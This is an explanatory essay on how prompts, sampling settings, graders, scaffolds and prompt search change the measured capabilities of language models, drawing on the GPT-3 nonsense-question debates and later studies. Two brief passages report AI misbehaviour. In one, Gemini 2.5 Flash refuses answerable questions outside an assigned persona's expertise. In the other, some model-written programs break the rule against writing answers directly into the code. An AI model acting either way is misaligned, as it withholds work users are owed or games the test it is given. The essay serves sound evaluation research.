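# How Prompting and Search Effort Affect the Measured Capabilities of Language Models

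## What a capability score measures and what a failure shows

A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. People usually measure what such a model can do with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and report the share it gets right. That score depends on the model and also on how the tester worded the question, how many answers the tester drew, how long the model could work, and whether anyone trained it further for the task. *Elicitation* is effort that brings out an ability a model already has. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's score on a given test and its score under the best elicitation known.

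Researchers disagree about whether tests more often underestimate models because the testing is careless or overestimate them because it is generous. An early dispute about this concerned GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that is very weak by current standards. The dispute is still a good case to study because GPT-3's answers changed so much with the prompt.

### From prompt to text

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe the core of a language model as one mathematical function. A list of tokens goes in, and a score for every token in the vocabulary comes out. GPT-3's vocabulary held about 50,000 tokens, so each step produced about 50,000 scores. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

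pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the *temperature*, a number the tester sets. The software picks one token at those odds, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the function again on the longer text. An answer of two hundred tokens takes two hundred rounds. Because every pick becomes part of the input for the next round, one unlucky token near the start can spoil the rest.

Temperature controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens. Suppose that at T = 1 the most likely token has a probability of 40 percent and the second most likely has 20 percent, a ratio of two to one. At T = 0.5 the ratio rises to four to one, and at T = 2 it falls to about 1.4 to one. At T = 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same text every time.

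The *prompt* is the text that the model starts from, including any instructions, examples and formatting. The original GPT-3 was not specifically trained to answer questions. It continued text, so a tester who wanted an answer had to write text that an answer would naturally follow.

### Six things behind one number

A benchmark score depends on the model, the prompt, the sampling settings, the compute budget, the scaffold and the grader. Evaluators also have to decide what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin include only the core function, with its architecture and trained weights, and treat everything else as background conditions of the test.

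A benchmark item is a *query*, such as the pair of numbers 23 and 34, and is distinct from the text the model reads. The tester needs a rule that turns each query into text, and one such rule produces "What is 23 + 34?" Adding four solved sums before the question changes the input but not the query, and it may also change the model's answer.

Sampling settings can also make a model look less capable than it is, in a way that is harder to notice. According to a comment under *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, if the most likely token leads to a mistake, GPT-3 will make that mistake on every run at temperature zero, even where sampling several answers at a higher temperature and ranking them would almost always give the right one. Repeating the question at temperature zero therefore tells a tester nothing new after the first run.

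The compute budget is the amount of computation the model may spend on its answer, usually counted in tokens. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) includes this budget in its definition of knowing. Under this definition, a system knows how to reach a given level of performance when w ≤ b, where b is the budget and w is the least work the system needs, given a fixed limit on how much extra information the tester may put in the input. Without b, the question of whether the system knows has no definite answer. For example, chess engines find better moves with more computation, but one engine may be stronger on a small budget while a rival gains more from a large one, so which plays better depends on how much computation they are allowed.

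A *scaffold* is the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts. A simple one builds a prompt, collects an answer, checks it, and either returns it or tries again. If the scaffold writes the model a hint, whether that counts as outside help depends on whether the tester includes the scaffold in the system being tested. Sunehag accepts either definition of the system but requires it to stay the same throughout a comparison. Harding and Sharadin add that scaffolding can become elaborate enough to amount to a new model.

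Then there is the grader, which may be a program, a model or a person. Sunehag calls a test *sound* if every output that passes it meets the real goal, and *complete* if every output that meets the goal passes. Ordinary software tests, which try a program on a handful of inputs, can be complete without being sound: a program that merely stores the expected values for those inputs passes all of them and fails on the next one. The size of the distortion has a simple form:

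success rate on the test − success rate on the goal = P(false pass) − P(false fail)

Harding and Sharadin cite a case in which GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task between two updates. The model had changed its code formatting superficially, and the grader marked the new format wrong.

### Capability and performance

A low score might reflect any of the many conditions that affect it. Harding and Sharadin borrow the distinction between *competence* and *performance* from the study of human language and mind. Their example is Kevin, who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries but makes mistakes in a dim room or when distracted. He still has the ability in those conditions, but they keep it from showing. Harding and Sharadin think a good deal of model testing confuses competence with performance, and they propose that a model has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed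 if it "tried". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses the same definition.

The inverted commas around "tried" matter because nobody can directly observe whether a model is trying. Sunehag's approach avoids the problem by treating a capability as the set of targets a system can reach within stated limits on work and input. In this sense, which is more useful for testing, a *capability* is what a model can do under stated conditions, and *performance* is what it did on one test.

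The definition of capability should also include reliability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM has a tiny but nonzero probability of giving any answer that a real model gives, yet nobody would conclude that it can do everything. A single right answer therefore means little until one knows how likely chance was to produce it. Random guessing is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, but it produces a particular string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 only about once in 10⁴⁷ tries.

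*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes three claims about a capability: that it is absent, partly present, or robustly present. These claims need very different evidence, and absence is the hardest to establish. Success beyond what chance would explain refutes a claim of complete absence, while a claim of robust presence requires success across a wide range of inputs.

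### Why a success proves more than a failure

In July 2020 the independent writer Gwern Branwen (2020) reminded people who were trying out GPT-3 that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Branwen wrote that prompts and sampling settings mattered a great deal, and that nearly every time GPT-3 had seemed to fail, a different prompt and different settings eventually worked, so "the failure was mine." Sabeti (2020) also concluded that month, in *GPT-3*, a post about prompts for fiction, that a failure shows that the prompt didn't work.

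A single working example shows that a model can do a task, because the claim is only that some prompt and settings succeed. The claim that a model can't do a task is harder to establish, since it means that all prompts and settings fail, and a tester has only tried a few. GPT-3 could read roughly two thousand tokens at a time, so the number of possible prompts is finite, but it is more than nine thousand digits long, which is far too many to test.

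Branwen compared testing a language model to giving a child an IQ test. Children rarely get a high score by accident, but any child can fail on purpose, and may do so if they dislike the psychologist. A competent psychologist builds some rapport first and doesn't report a sulking child's score as a measure of intelligence.

GPT-3 had no feelings about its testers, so the comparison needs a different mechanism. Nostalgebraist (2021) offers one in *larger language models may disappoint you*. A mouse in a maze wants the food at the end, so it will use whatever skill it has to get there. But training rewarded GPT-3 only for predicting how a text continues, and many of the texts came from people who were ignorant, joking or wrong. Predicting a writer's text well includes reproducing the mistakes that writer would make. If a prompt reads like the start of a silly text, the better prediction is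 more silliness, even if the model could have produced something else.

Marcus and Davis (2020), who criticized GPT-3, answered some of this in *GPT-3, Bloviator*. They said OpenAI had not given them research access, so a colleague ran their questions for them and they could test only a small number. They still found serious errors in every area they tried. This is fair evidence that GPT-3 was unreliable under their prompts, but not enough to show that it "has no idea what it's talking about", as their subtitle claims. Nostalgebraist also objected that they had marked GPT-3's sentence about "the spirit of the season" as meaningless, although nobody could tell from the prompt which season it was.

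Branwen's slogan is about proof, and failed prompts can be evidence of inability without proving it. Twenty careful and varied prompts that all fail are much better evidence than a single careless one. The concern also applies to models other than GPT-3. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that standard prompts hid what large models could do on 7.7 percent of benchmark problems.

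### The nonsense questions

In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Lacker (2020) gave GPT-3 OpenAI's suggested default prompt for questions and answers, a short series of factual questions with correct replies. GPT-3 then did well on trivia and many common-sense questions. But when asked nonsense questions, it replied that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. Lacker concluded that GPT-3 didn't quite know how to object to a nonsense question. Many people later cited the post as proof that GPT-3 was stupid, but Lacker had noted that the prompt contained no nonsense questions and that another prompt might do better.

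Nick Cammarata of OpenAI soon found a prompt that did this. It described a conversation with "a brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and it gave two examples. In *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, Sabeti tested the prompt on the bonks question and looked at the token probabilities. The token "yo" had 35.91 percent and the runner-up, "A", had 17.50 percent. When Sabeti forced the runner-up, GPT-3 produced the claim that a quoit has two bonks. The same model could therefore produce both the refusal and the confabulation, and the prompt had changed how likely each was. At temperature zero, GPT-3 refused every time, but at 1 it would have begun with "yo" only about a third of the time.

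Sabeti then wrote a longer prompt, with six nonsense examples among the ordinary ones, and ran a larger test. GPT-3 caught 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Most of the sensible questions it refused were ones it couldn't have answered, such as what someone had in his pocket. But it also refused at first to explain how a computer hard drive works. Sabeti noticed that both "How" questions in the prompt were nonsense, and adding two ordinary ones fixed the problem. The 29 accepted questions include this one. GPT-3 also refused to say where people learn the piano, after a prompt example about rocks learning the piano.

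How often a model rejects sensible questions matters as much as how often it catches nonsense ones, because a program that printed "yo be real" for every input would catch all 15 of the nonsense questions.

The argument resumed in 2022, when Douglas Hofstadter and David Bender published new nonsense questions in *The Economist* and concluded that GPT-3 was hollow. In *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, Rictic (2022) replied with a prompt that told GPT-3 to answer nonsense questions with "yo be real". Rictic flipped a coin before each turn to choose between a real question and a nonsense one, and reported that GPT-3 distinguished the two in a single run without retries. Ernest Davis (2022), who had criticized GPT-3 two years earlier, suspected that it was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He tested this by telling GPT-3 to answer the question, say "I don't know", or say "yo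 be real" if the question was pure nonsense. He included three examples in the prompt and published every question he ran.

GPT-3 responded "yo be real" to three meaningful questions, including whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system. It answered "I don't know" when Davis asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address. Five of its seven real answers were correct. In one of the errors, it predicted a solar eclipse over Buffalo on both April 7, 2024, and April 8, the correct date. Davis concluded that, on a very small sample, GPT-3 sorted the three categories better than chance but not reliably.

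His suspicion also explains a good part of Sabeti's results, though perhaps not all of them. Whether a bulldozer fits inside a breadbox is a very unusual question, and GPT-3 answered yes instead of refusing it. It refused none of six such questions and got four wrong.

One commenter under rictic's post ran the prompt and found that GPT-3 treated a question about Warren Harding's great-grandparents as nonsense. Another reran the questions, drawing twenty answers for each and keeping only the most likely one. GPT-3 then answered most of the obscure questions much more sensibly, saying that there was no record, but it replied "yo be real" when asked whether ten elephants fit in a Tesla, which it had answered correctly the first time. By the end of 2022, a commenter had reported that ChatGPT handled Hofstadter and Bender's questions without a special prompt, but the general problem has lasted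 longer. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) compares mechanics problems with flawed versions of the same problems and reports that the ability to do the calculation and the ability to reject a flawed problem do not always go together.

So the failures Lacker found didn't show that GPT-3 was unable to spot nonsense, since the "yo be real" prompts showed that it could to some degree. Davis showed that it was less able to do so than the best transcripts suggested. These findings are consistent when each is stated with its test conditions.

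### When no failure counts

If failure never proves that a model lacks an ability, the claim that it has the ability cannot be falsified. A single working prompt would confirm that claim, but however many prompts fail, its defender can reply that the right one has not been found. The claim that no prompt works can still be tested, because one working prompt would refute it, though no number of failures can confirm it. Someone who claims that every task has a prompt that works, and blames the tester for every failure, is no longer saying anything about the model.

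Testers can avoid overclaiming from a failure by reporting how hard they tried. "GPT-3 can't recognize nonsense" is a claim about every possible prompt. "With this prompt and these three examples, GPT-3 refused three meaningful questions" covers only one, so a better prompt found later can't refute it. In Sunehag's general version, if a test is complete and every input up to a certain length fails it within a certain work budget, then the goal is out of reach within those limits. In practice nobody tries every input, so a failure supports a claim only about the prompts, settings and budget the tester used. If the tester draws many answers from one prompt, repeated failure also gives a numerical upper bound on the success rate. Such a claim is narrower than "the model can't", but other people can check it and can improve on the result by trying harder.

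### When the prompt does the work

The opposite objection is that a good enough prompt might supply the ability instead of revealing it. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model prints the correct answer without adding, so the success of this prompt is no evidence that the model can add.

Real cases, including the "yo be real" prompt, are less clear. A commenter under rictic's post pointed out how much information that prompt gives the model. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so without a warning, a model might start with a probability of about 1 in 10,000 that a question is nonsense. With the prompt's warning that some questions are nonsense, the starting probability might be 1 in 3. These numbers are guesses, but with them, reaching 80 percent confidence would take evidence from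 the question itself that multiplies the odds by about 40,000 without the warning and by 8 with it. A crude cue, such as "prime number" appearing next to "Obama", might provide a factor of 8, but not 40,000. The prompt did uncover some ability to sort questions, but it also made the problem much easier than the one Hofstadter and Bender had been asking about.

Nostalgebraist objects more broadly to hand-tuned prompts because each round of tuning adds some of the person's knowledge of language and the task, until the test measures the person and the model working together. Another objection is that tuning skews comparisons between models, because people spend their effort on the newest and largest model and hardly any on smaller ones. Nostalgebraist grants that if one prompt works on every variation of a task, the model itself must be able to do it.

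That concession suggests a workable rule, in which the tester settles the prompt first and then chooses many new questions with different answers. An instruction to print 57 then fails on the second sum. Sunehag's limit on input length has a similar effect, since a short prompt can hold a method but not a thousand answers. The limit isn't complete protection, because naming the faulty function in a code repair task takes only a few words and may remove most of the work. Sunehag classes that hint as assistance even though it gives no patch. A tester can still allow such a hint if every model in the comparison gets the same one and the tester reports it with the score.

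## How the wording of a prompt changes the score

Rewording a prompt can change what the model computes, as when an added worked example shows it what kind of answer to produce. Rewording can also change only the form of the answer, so that a grading program that accepts only "B" marks "the second option" wrong. A lower score alone doesn't show whether the model got worse at the task or the grader failed to recognise its answers, and much of the debate about prompts is over which of these happened.

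### Worked examples

OpenAI tested GPT-3 in 2020 mainly with *few-shot* prompts, which put a few solved examples before the question. A *zero-shot* prompt has none. GPT-3 usually scored higher with more examples, and the title of OpenAI's paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, suggests that it learned each task from them. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, doubted this. A handful of translated sentences can't teach anyone French, so they thought the examples mostly indicated which task, of those GPT-3 could already do, the tester wanted. If so, a clear zero-shot prompt should work about as well.

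Reynolds and McDonell tested this on French-to-English translation, using the prompt "French: [sentence] English:". They scored the results with BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one. On a version of GPT-3 that they believed had 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), this prompt scored 33.3 with no examples, while OpenAI's format with ten examples scored 27.9. On a version with about 6.7 billion, the colon prompt scored lower than OpenAI's format, 23.5 against 25.1. Adding one example to the colon prompt lowered the score on both models, from 33.3 to 27.6 on the larger one. After reading the outputs, Reynolds and McDonell concluded that GPT-3 was treating the example as part of a continuing story, so that its meaning carried over into the next translation.

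They showed that OpenAI's zero-shot score for the larger model, 22.4, underestimated what it could do without examples by about eleven points, and that changing the prompt's layout was enough to recover the difference. They didn't show that examples are useless, because this was one task and limits on their access kept them from repeating OpenAI's test with 64 examples, for which OpenAI had reported 38.3.

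Adding examples to a prompt can lower a model's score. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with and without examples. Five of the six models had lower average accuracy with examples, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 43.5 to 33.1 percent. Current models have had a lot of training in following instructions, so a plain description of the task is usually enough. Examples may also conflict with the prompt's instructions if they use a different answer format.

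### Asking for steps

A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. If it has to answer a long problem immediately, it must solve the whole problem in the computation for the first token or two. A *chain-of-thought* prompt gets the model to write out intermediate steps first, and each step becomes input for the next. The prompt therefore changes the computation that produces the answer, however the answer is graded.

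Suzgun and colleagues showed in 2022 that language models can score much higher when the examples in a prompt include the reasoning as well as the answers, rather than the answers alone. They used 23 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, choosing tasks where earlier models had scored below the average human rater. With reasoning in the examples, Google's PaLM beat the average rater on 10 of the 23 tasks, and OpenAI's Codex did so on 17. Some of those tasks had seemed too hard for language models only because testers had asked for the answer straight away.

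That gain has mostly disappeared, because developers now train models to write out steps unprompted. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, measured what was left of it in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025). They used GPQA Diamond, which has 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and asked each question 25 times per prompt. One prompt told the model to think step by step, and another told it to answer directly without explanation. Among models without built-in reasoning, the step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the 4.4-point gain for GPT-4o-mini was not statistically significant.

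Part of these gains comes from restoring written steps that the other prompt had suppressed. When Meincke and colleagues gave no instruction about steps, many of the models still wrote some out. Adding "think step by step" to an ordinary question therefore helps less than the comparison suggests.

Longer answers also give a model more chances to make mistakes. When Gemini 1.5 Pro worked in steps, the share of questions it answered correctly on all 25 attempts fell by 17.2 points, because it sometimes made mistakes on questions it otherwise always got right. Prompting for steps hardly helped models trained to reason before answering. o3-mini gained 2.9 points and o4-mini 3.1, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3, and the answers took 20 to 80 percent longer. Romanou and colleagues also found little difference for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 93.0 percent with a chain-of-thought prompt and 92.0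 percent without one. Giving a reasoning model a larger reasoning budget is a different intervention and has larger effects.

### Personas

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all advised users to give a model a role, such as a world-class Python developer. There was reason to expect this to work with the original GPT-3, because text that begins as the work of an expert is more likely to continue correctly. Reynolds and McDonell tried a prompt in which a "masterful French translator" flawlessly translates the sentence. This prompt scored three points higher than the colon prompt on the smaller model and very slightly lower on the larger one.

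*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested personas on six newer models, using GPQA Diamond and 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a popular general-knowledge benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona reliably beat the plain prompt for any model, even when the expert's field matched the question. The only significant improvement on that benchmark came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child who sometimes mixes things up, which added 9.8 points. The study made dozens of comparisons, so that gain may well be luck. On MMLU-Pro, expert personas improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's score, with an engineering expert adding 8.9 points, but they didn't help the other five models.

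Personas with little knowledge had a larger effect than expert personas. All three (a layperson, a young child and a toddler) lowered o4-mini's score on GPQA Diamond. This is probably because training has already pushed these models towards correct answers, so telling them to be experts adds nothing, while telling them to be ignorant can change their answers. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, told Penn Today that people had expected personas to help a lot when language models first came out, "but it matters less today."

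When a question fell outside the expertise of its assigned persona, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of 25 attempts, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant knowledge. A grader counts these refusals as wrong answers, although the model may have been able to answer all the questions.

### Format and the grader

Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023 that trivial changes to spacing, capitalization or the separator after a label could change a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, a figure they observed with Llama 2 13B. In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking. Judged by these two studies alone, a benchmark result from a single prompt would be close to worthless.

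In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the grading method was responsible for changes in score between prompts. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates for each. The templates reworded the instructions, labelled the options with letters or numbers, and asked for the answer in different forms, but did not change the question itself. Multiple-choice questions are often graded by *log-likelihood scoring*, in which the model doesn't write an answer and the software instead counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice. Hua and colleagues compared this method with letting the model write an answer and having a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether it matched the correct one.

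On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Google's Gemma 2 scored between 25 and 90 percent under log-likelihood scoring, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the mean was 90 percent and the standard deviation was half a point. One template helps explain the wide range under log-likelihood scoring. Its instruction is to begin the answer with "I have chosen option". A model that follows this instruction will start with "I", so each answer letter on its own is an unlikely first token, and the ranking of those small probabilities may not match the answer the model would have written.

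Model rankings also became more consistent across templates. Hua and colleagues measured how well the rankings under each pair of templates agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For four small open-weight models on ARC-Challenge, the average agreement rose from 0.30 with log-likelihood scoring to 0.92 with the judge.

A grading program can work as well as a judge if it accepts every correct form of an answer. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognises equivalent expressions, and its rankings were about as stable as the judge's. The improvement also appears in an older model, so it is not explained by newer models being more robust. For Llama 2 7B, released in 2023, the standard deviation across prompts was 14.1 points with the usual scoring and 1.8 with the judge, and mean accuracy rose from 37 to 56 percent.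 At least for changes of template, much of the variation that caused early alarm came from the grading method.

Their hardest benchmark, GPQA Diamond, fits this account less well. The ranking agreement for the same four models reached only 0.50 there, even with the judge. Hua and colleagues also had three students mark Gemma 2's answers to 50 GPQA Diamond questions under all twelve templates. The verdict was the same under every template for 52 percent of the questions. On the other 48 percent, Gemma 2 was right under some templates and wrong under others. Hua and colleagues cite this as evidence that wording has little effect, which seems too favorable a reading of the result.

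### Brittlebench and its typos

Romanou and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion a year later. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families, and changed the text in four ways. They damaged words with typos, stray spaces and deletions; put quotation marks, spaces or blank lines at both ends of the prompt; added material such as a persona or an emotional appeal; and had GPT-4o paraphrase the question. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

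| Model | Damaged words | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that frontier models are sensitive to prompts in much the same way as small ones. The first column supports this conclusion, but the second doesn't, because padding lowered the scores of the two commercial models by less than two points and that of Llama 3.1 8B by more than twenty. Both commercial models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

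Differences in method explain most of the apparent conflict between *Brittlebench* and the work of Hua and colleagues. The closest equivalent in *Brittlebench* to a new template is a paraphrase, and paraphrasing lowered scores by at most 1.2 points for every model except GPT-5. The two studies therefore nearly agree on the kind of change they both tested. The larger drops in *Brittlebench* come mainly from damaged words and padding, which Hua and colleagues did not test. The damage was heavy, since each word had a 50 percent chance of getting a typo by default. When Romanou and colleagues checked that the questions were still answerable, a model acting as judge found the crucial information intact in 99.8 percent of a sample, but the questions could still have been harder to read.

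Grading may explain some of the rest. *Brittlebench* instructed the models to put their final choice inside a special tag, and its software read only the tag's contents. A model that answered correctly but left out the tag because the prompt was garbled would have received no credit. This is the kind of rigid matching that Hua and colleagues blame.

A separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5 suggests how large the effect of failed answer extraction may be. Romanou and colleagues left out questions where the software failed to extract an answer, and found that typos, deleted words and extra spaces lowered the model's score by 2.8 points without a chain-of-thought prompt. In the main results, the same three changes lowered it by 5.1 points on average. The comparison is rough because the separate analysis pools all the questions, so MMLU, by far the largest benchmark, accounts for most of the result.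 A judge could settle how much extraction failures matter by regrading the original outputs.

Some failures were real. On HumanEval, where a model writes short programs and the grader runs them, Qwen 3 32B's score fell from 37.2 percent to 0.9 percent when words in the prompt were damaged. The model copied the stray spaces into its code, producing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)". The intended logic was fine, but the code doesn't run, so a fair grader should fail it.

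GPT-5's loss of 5.7 points on paraphrases is harder to explain. Romanou and colleagues ran the model with minimal reasoning and only once per prompt, and their 95 percent interval for the loss runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points. The loss could reflect a real weakness of GPT-5 in that setting, or it could be mostly noise.

### Steady averages and unsteady answers

A model's average can stay the same while its answers to individual questions change a great deal. Suppose that each of two prompts gets 50 of 100 questions right. If they are the same 50, the wording makes no difference. If they are opposite halves, every answer depends on the wording, yet the benchmark score is 50 percent both times. Romanou and colleagues separate these cases with a standard identity. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

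Var(Y) = Var over questions (average of Y over prompts) + average over questions (variance of Y over prompts)

In the example, if the model gets the same 50 right with both prompts, the first term is 0.25 and the second is zero, and if it gets opposite halves right, the values swap. Romanou and colleagues found that the second term made up roughly half of the total for most of the open-weight models and a little over a quarter for the commercial ones. They treat these shares as upper limits because they ran each prompt only once, so they couldn't separate the effect of the wording from variation between runs of the same prompt.

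In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at Wharton asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini every GPQA Diamond question 100 times with each of four prompts. They set the temperature to zero, but hosted models' answers still vary a little at that setting, probably because tiny rounding differences in a provider's hardware can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen.

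Because the answers varied between attempts, the score depended on how many attempts had to be right for a question to count. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o got about 30 percent of the questions right on all 100 attempts, about 36 percent on at least 90, and about 47 percent on at least 51. Someone who can't tolerate errors needs the first figure, while someone who plans to ask repeatedly and take the majority answer can use the last.

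Meincke and colleagues compare GPT-4o's 30 percent with the 25 percent expected from guessing and report no significant difference. But the 25 percent baseline applies only to a guesser who picks one letter for each question and repeats it on every attempt. Someone who guessed afresh each time would get all 100 attempts right on about one in 10⁶⁰ questions, and would score practically zero even on the majority standard. GPT-4o's 30 percent therefore shows poor reliability, but it doesn't mean the model was only guessing.

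Removing the instruction about how to format the answer lowered GPT-4o's score by 8.6 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 12.1 on the strictest standard. It did not significantly change either model's score on the majority standard. The instruction seems to have made the answers more consistent without changing what the models usually said.

Meincke and colleagues also compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question." GPT-4o did about equally well with both across the whole benchmark. But on one question it was right 61 more times in 100 with "Please", and on another it was right 63 fewer times. Nobody has a good explanation for these differences. Politeness could therefore matter a lot when testing whether a model can answer a particular question, even though it hardly affects the average score.

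### Searching for a prompt

If nobody can predict how small changes to a prompt will affect the score, it makes sense to try many of them. *Automatic prompt optimisation* uses a program to do this. The program proposes a prompt, runs the model with it on a set of practice questions, scores the answers, and uses the result to write the next version. When the time or money runs out, the program keeps the prompt with the best practice score, and the tester then tests the model with that prompt on questions not used in the search.

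The methods differ mainly in how they revise the prompt. A simple one makes random changes and keeps whatever scores higher. GEPA, which Agrawal and colleagues published in 2025, gives a language model the records of each attempt, including error messages, and has it describe what went wrong in plain words and revise the prompt accordingly. GEPA also keeps prompts that do best on some practice questions, even if their average score is mediocre, because one of them may contain a useful instruction that the others lack.

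The winning prompt's practice score is nearly always too high, because the search selects partly for luck. Suppose five prompts would each get half of all questions right, and each is scored on 195 practice questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 195), or 3.6 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the five scores will on average be about four points above the prompts' true accuracy. Prompts tested on the same questions tend to make the same mistakes, which shrinks the effect, but the final test on fresh questions is still necessary.

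*The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, compared manual and automatic methods on one task and concluded that automatic search followed by human revision worked best. It also advised prompt writers to work with experts in the subject, who know what a good answer looks like and why. This is good advice for getting useful work out of a model, but for measurement it raises the worry from the previous section that the person improving the prompt is also supplying some of the ability.

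### When a stronger model writes the scaffold

That worry is more serious when a stronger model improves the prompt and also writes software. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models build scaffolds for a weak one, GPT-5.4-mini, without training it. The four benchmarks tested understanding of what characters in a story know, believe or want. Each builder got 195 practice questions with answers and could write anything, including prompts, answer checks, or ordinary code that solved the problem outright. It ran its scaffold on the practice questions, studied the errors and revised the scaffold, about five times on average. A person then ran the finished scaffold on the full test set.

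With a plain prompt, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.8 percent. With a scaffold, it averaged 76.3 percent over 57 runs, and its best run, which used a scaffold built by GPT-5.5, reached 91.2 percent. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9 percent without a scaffold. Results tended to be better when a better model built the scaffold, but more rounds of revision didn't predict a better result. The practice scores were only 2.1 points too high on average, so the scaffolds had not just memorised the practice questions.

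In BigToM, one of the four benchmarks, something changes in a story and the answer depends on whether a character noticed. The best builders identified this pattern and wrote it into their scaffolds as fixed rules. GPT-5.5's scaffolds averaged 100 percent on BigToM, while GPT-5.4-mini alone had scored 50.3 percent, about chance on two-choice questions. When a scaffold's rules determine every answer, removing GPT-5.4-mini would not change the score.

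The safeguard from the previous section, settling the prompt first and then testing it on many new questions, doesn't catch this. The BigToM rules contain a good general method, but GPT-5.4-mini didn't come up with it.

Part of the gain on BigToM may be ordinary elicitation. Qian and colleagues also had GPT-5.4-mini build scaffolds for itself, and these reached 98.1 percent. The weak model could evidently find most of the rules when it had practice questions, a place to run code and several rounds of revision, even though it didn't apply them when asked a question without this help. But on MuMA-ToM, a benchmark about several characters and their goals, it scored 46.9 percent with no scaffold, 47.4 with its own scaffolds and 85.7 with scaffolds built by GPT-5.5. That larger gain depended on a stronger builder, although GPT-5.4-mini still did nearly all the answering. The GPT-5.5 scaffolds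 may have contained some of that model's understanding of the problem, or they may just have been a much better way to ask.

Some of the improvement probably came from grading again. All 57 scaffolds contained code to make sure that the software could read the chosen option, and a little over half contained a rule-based solver. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a stronger target, scored 98 percent on MuMA-ToM with the plain prompt but only 49 percent on BigToM. It would be odd for a model that follows several characters' goals almost perfectly to do no better than chance on the simpler task, so the plain prompt may have failed to convey what BigToM required. Scaffolds raised the model's score on BigToM by 42 points and slightly lowered its scores on MuMA-ToM and one other benchmark.

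When a large model writes a program that prompts a small model, one way to see how much each contributes is to record the large model's own answers. In *Code-Guided Reasoning for Small Language Models*, Biswas, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a large model write a separate Python program for every multiple-choice question. The program split the problem into parts, called a small model several times and chose an answer from its replies. The large model also stored its own answer, which the small model never received. Across six small models and 20,498 results, the small models scored 23.3 percent alone and 62.4 percent inside the programs. The large model's stored answers were right 79.2 percent of the time.

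The 39-point gain has several causes. On a question about where fog is most likely, with four options including a marsh, the small model alone answered "E", which wasn't an option. The program added an explanation that fog forms when air near the ground cools to its dew point, compared the moisture in each place, and got the right answer from the same model. It had both corrected the answer format and supplied the physics. The programs also called the small model an average of about seven times per question instead of once, and some broke the rule against writing the answer directly into the code.

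Biswas and colleagues therefore also looked only at model-benchmark pairs where the small model scored above 30 percent on its own, which excludes most cases of simple format failure. The gain on these pairs was 14.1 points. This still doesn't separate the small model's ability from the help in the program. A tester could separate them better by keeping the programs fixed and replacing the small model with random guesses, since any remaining score would come from the programs.

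## What repeated sampling reveals about a model's knowledge

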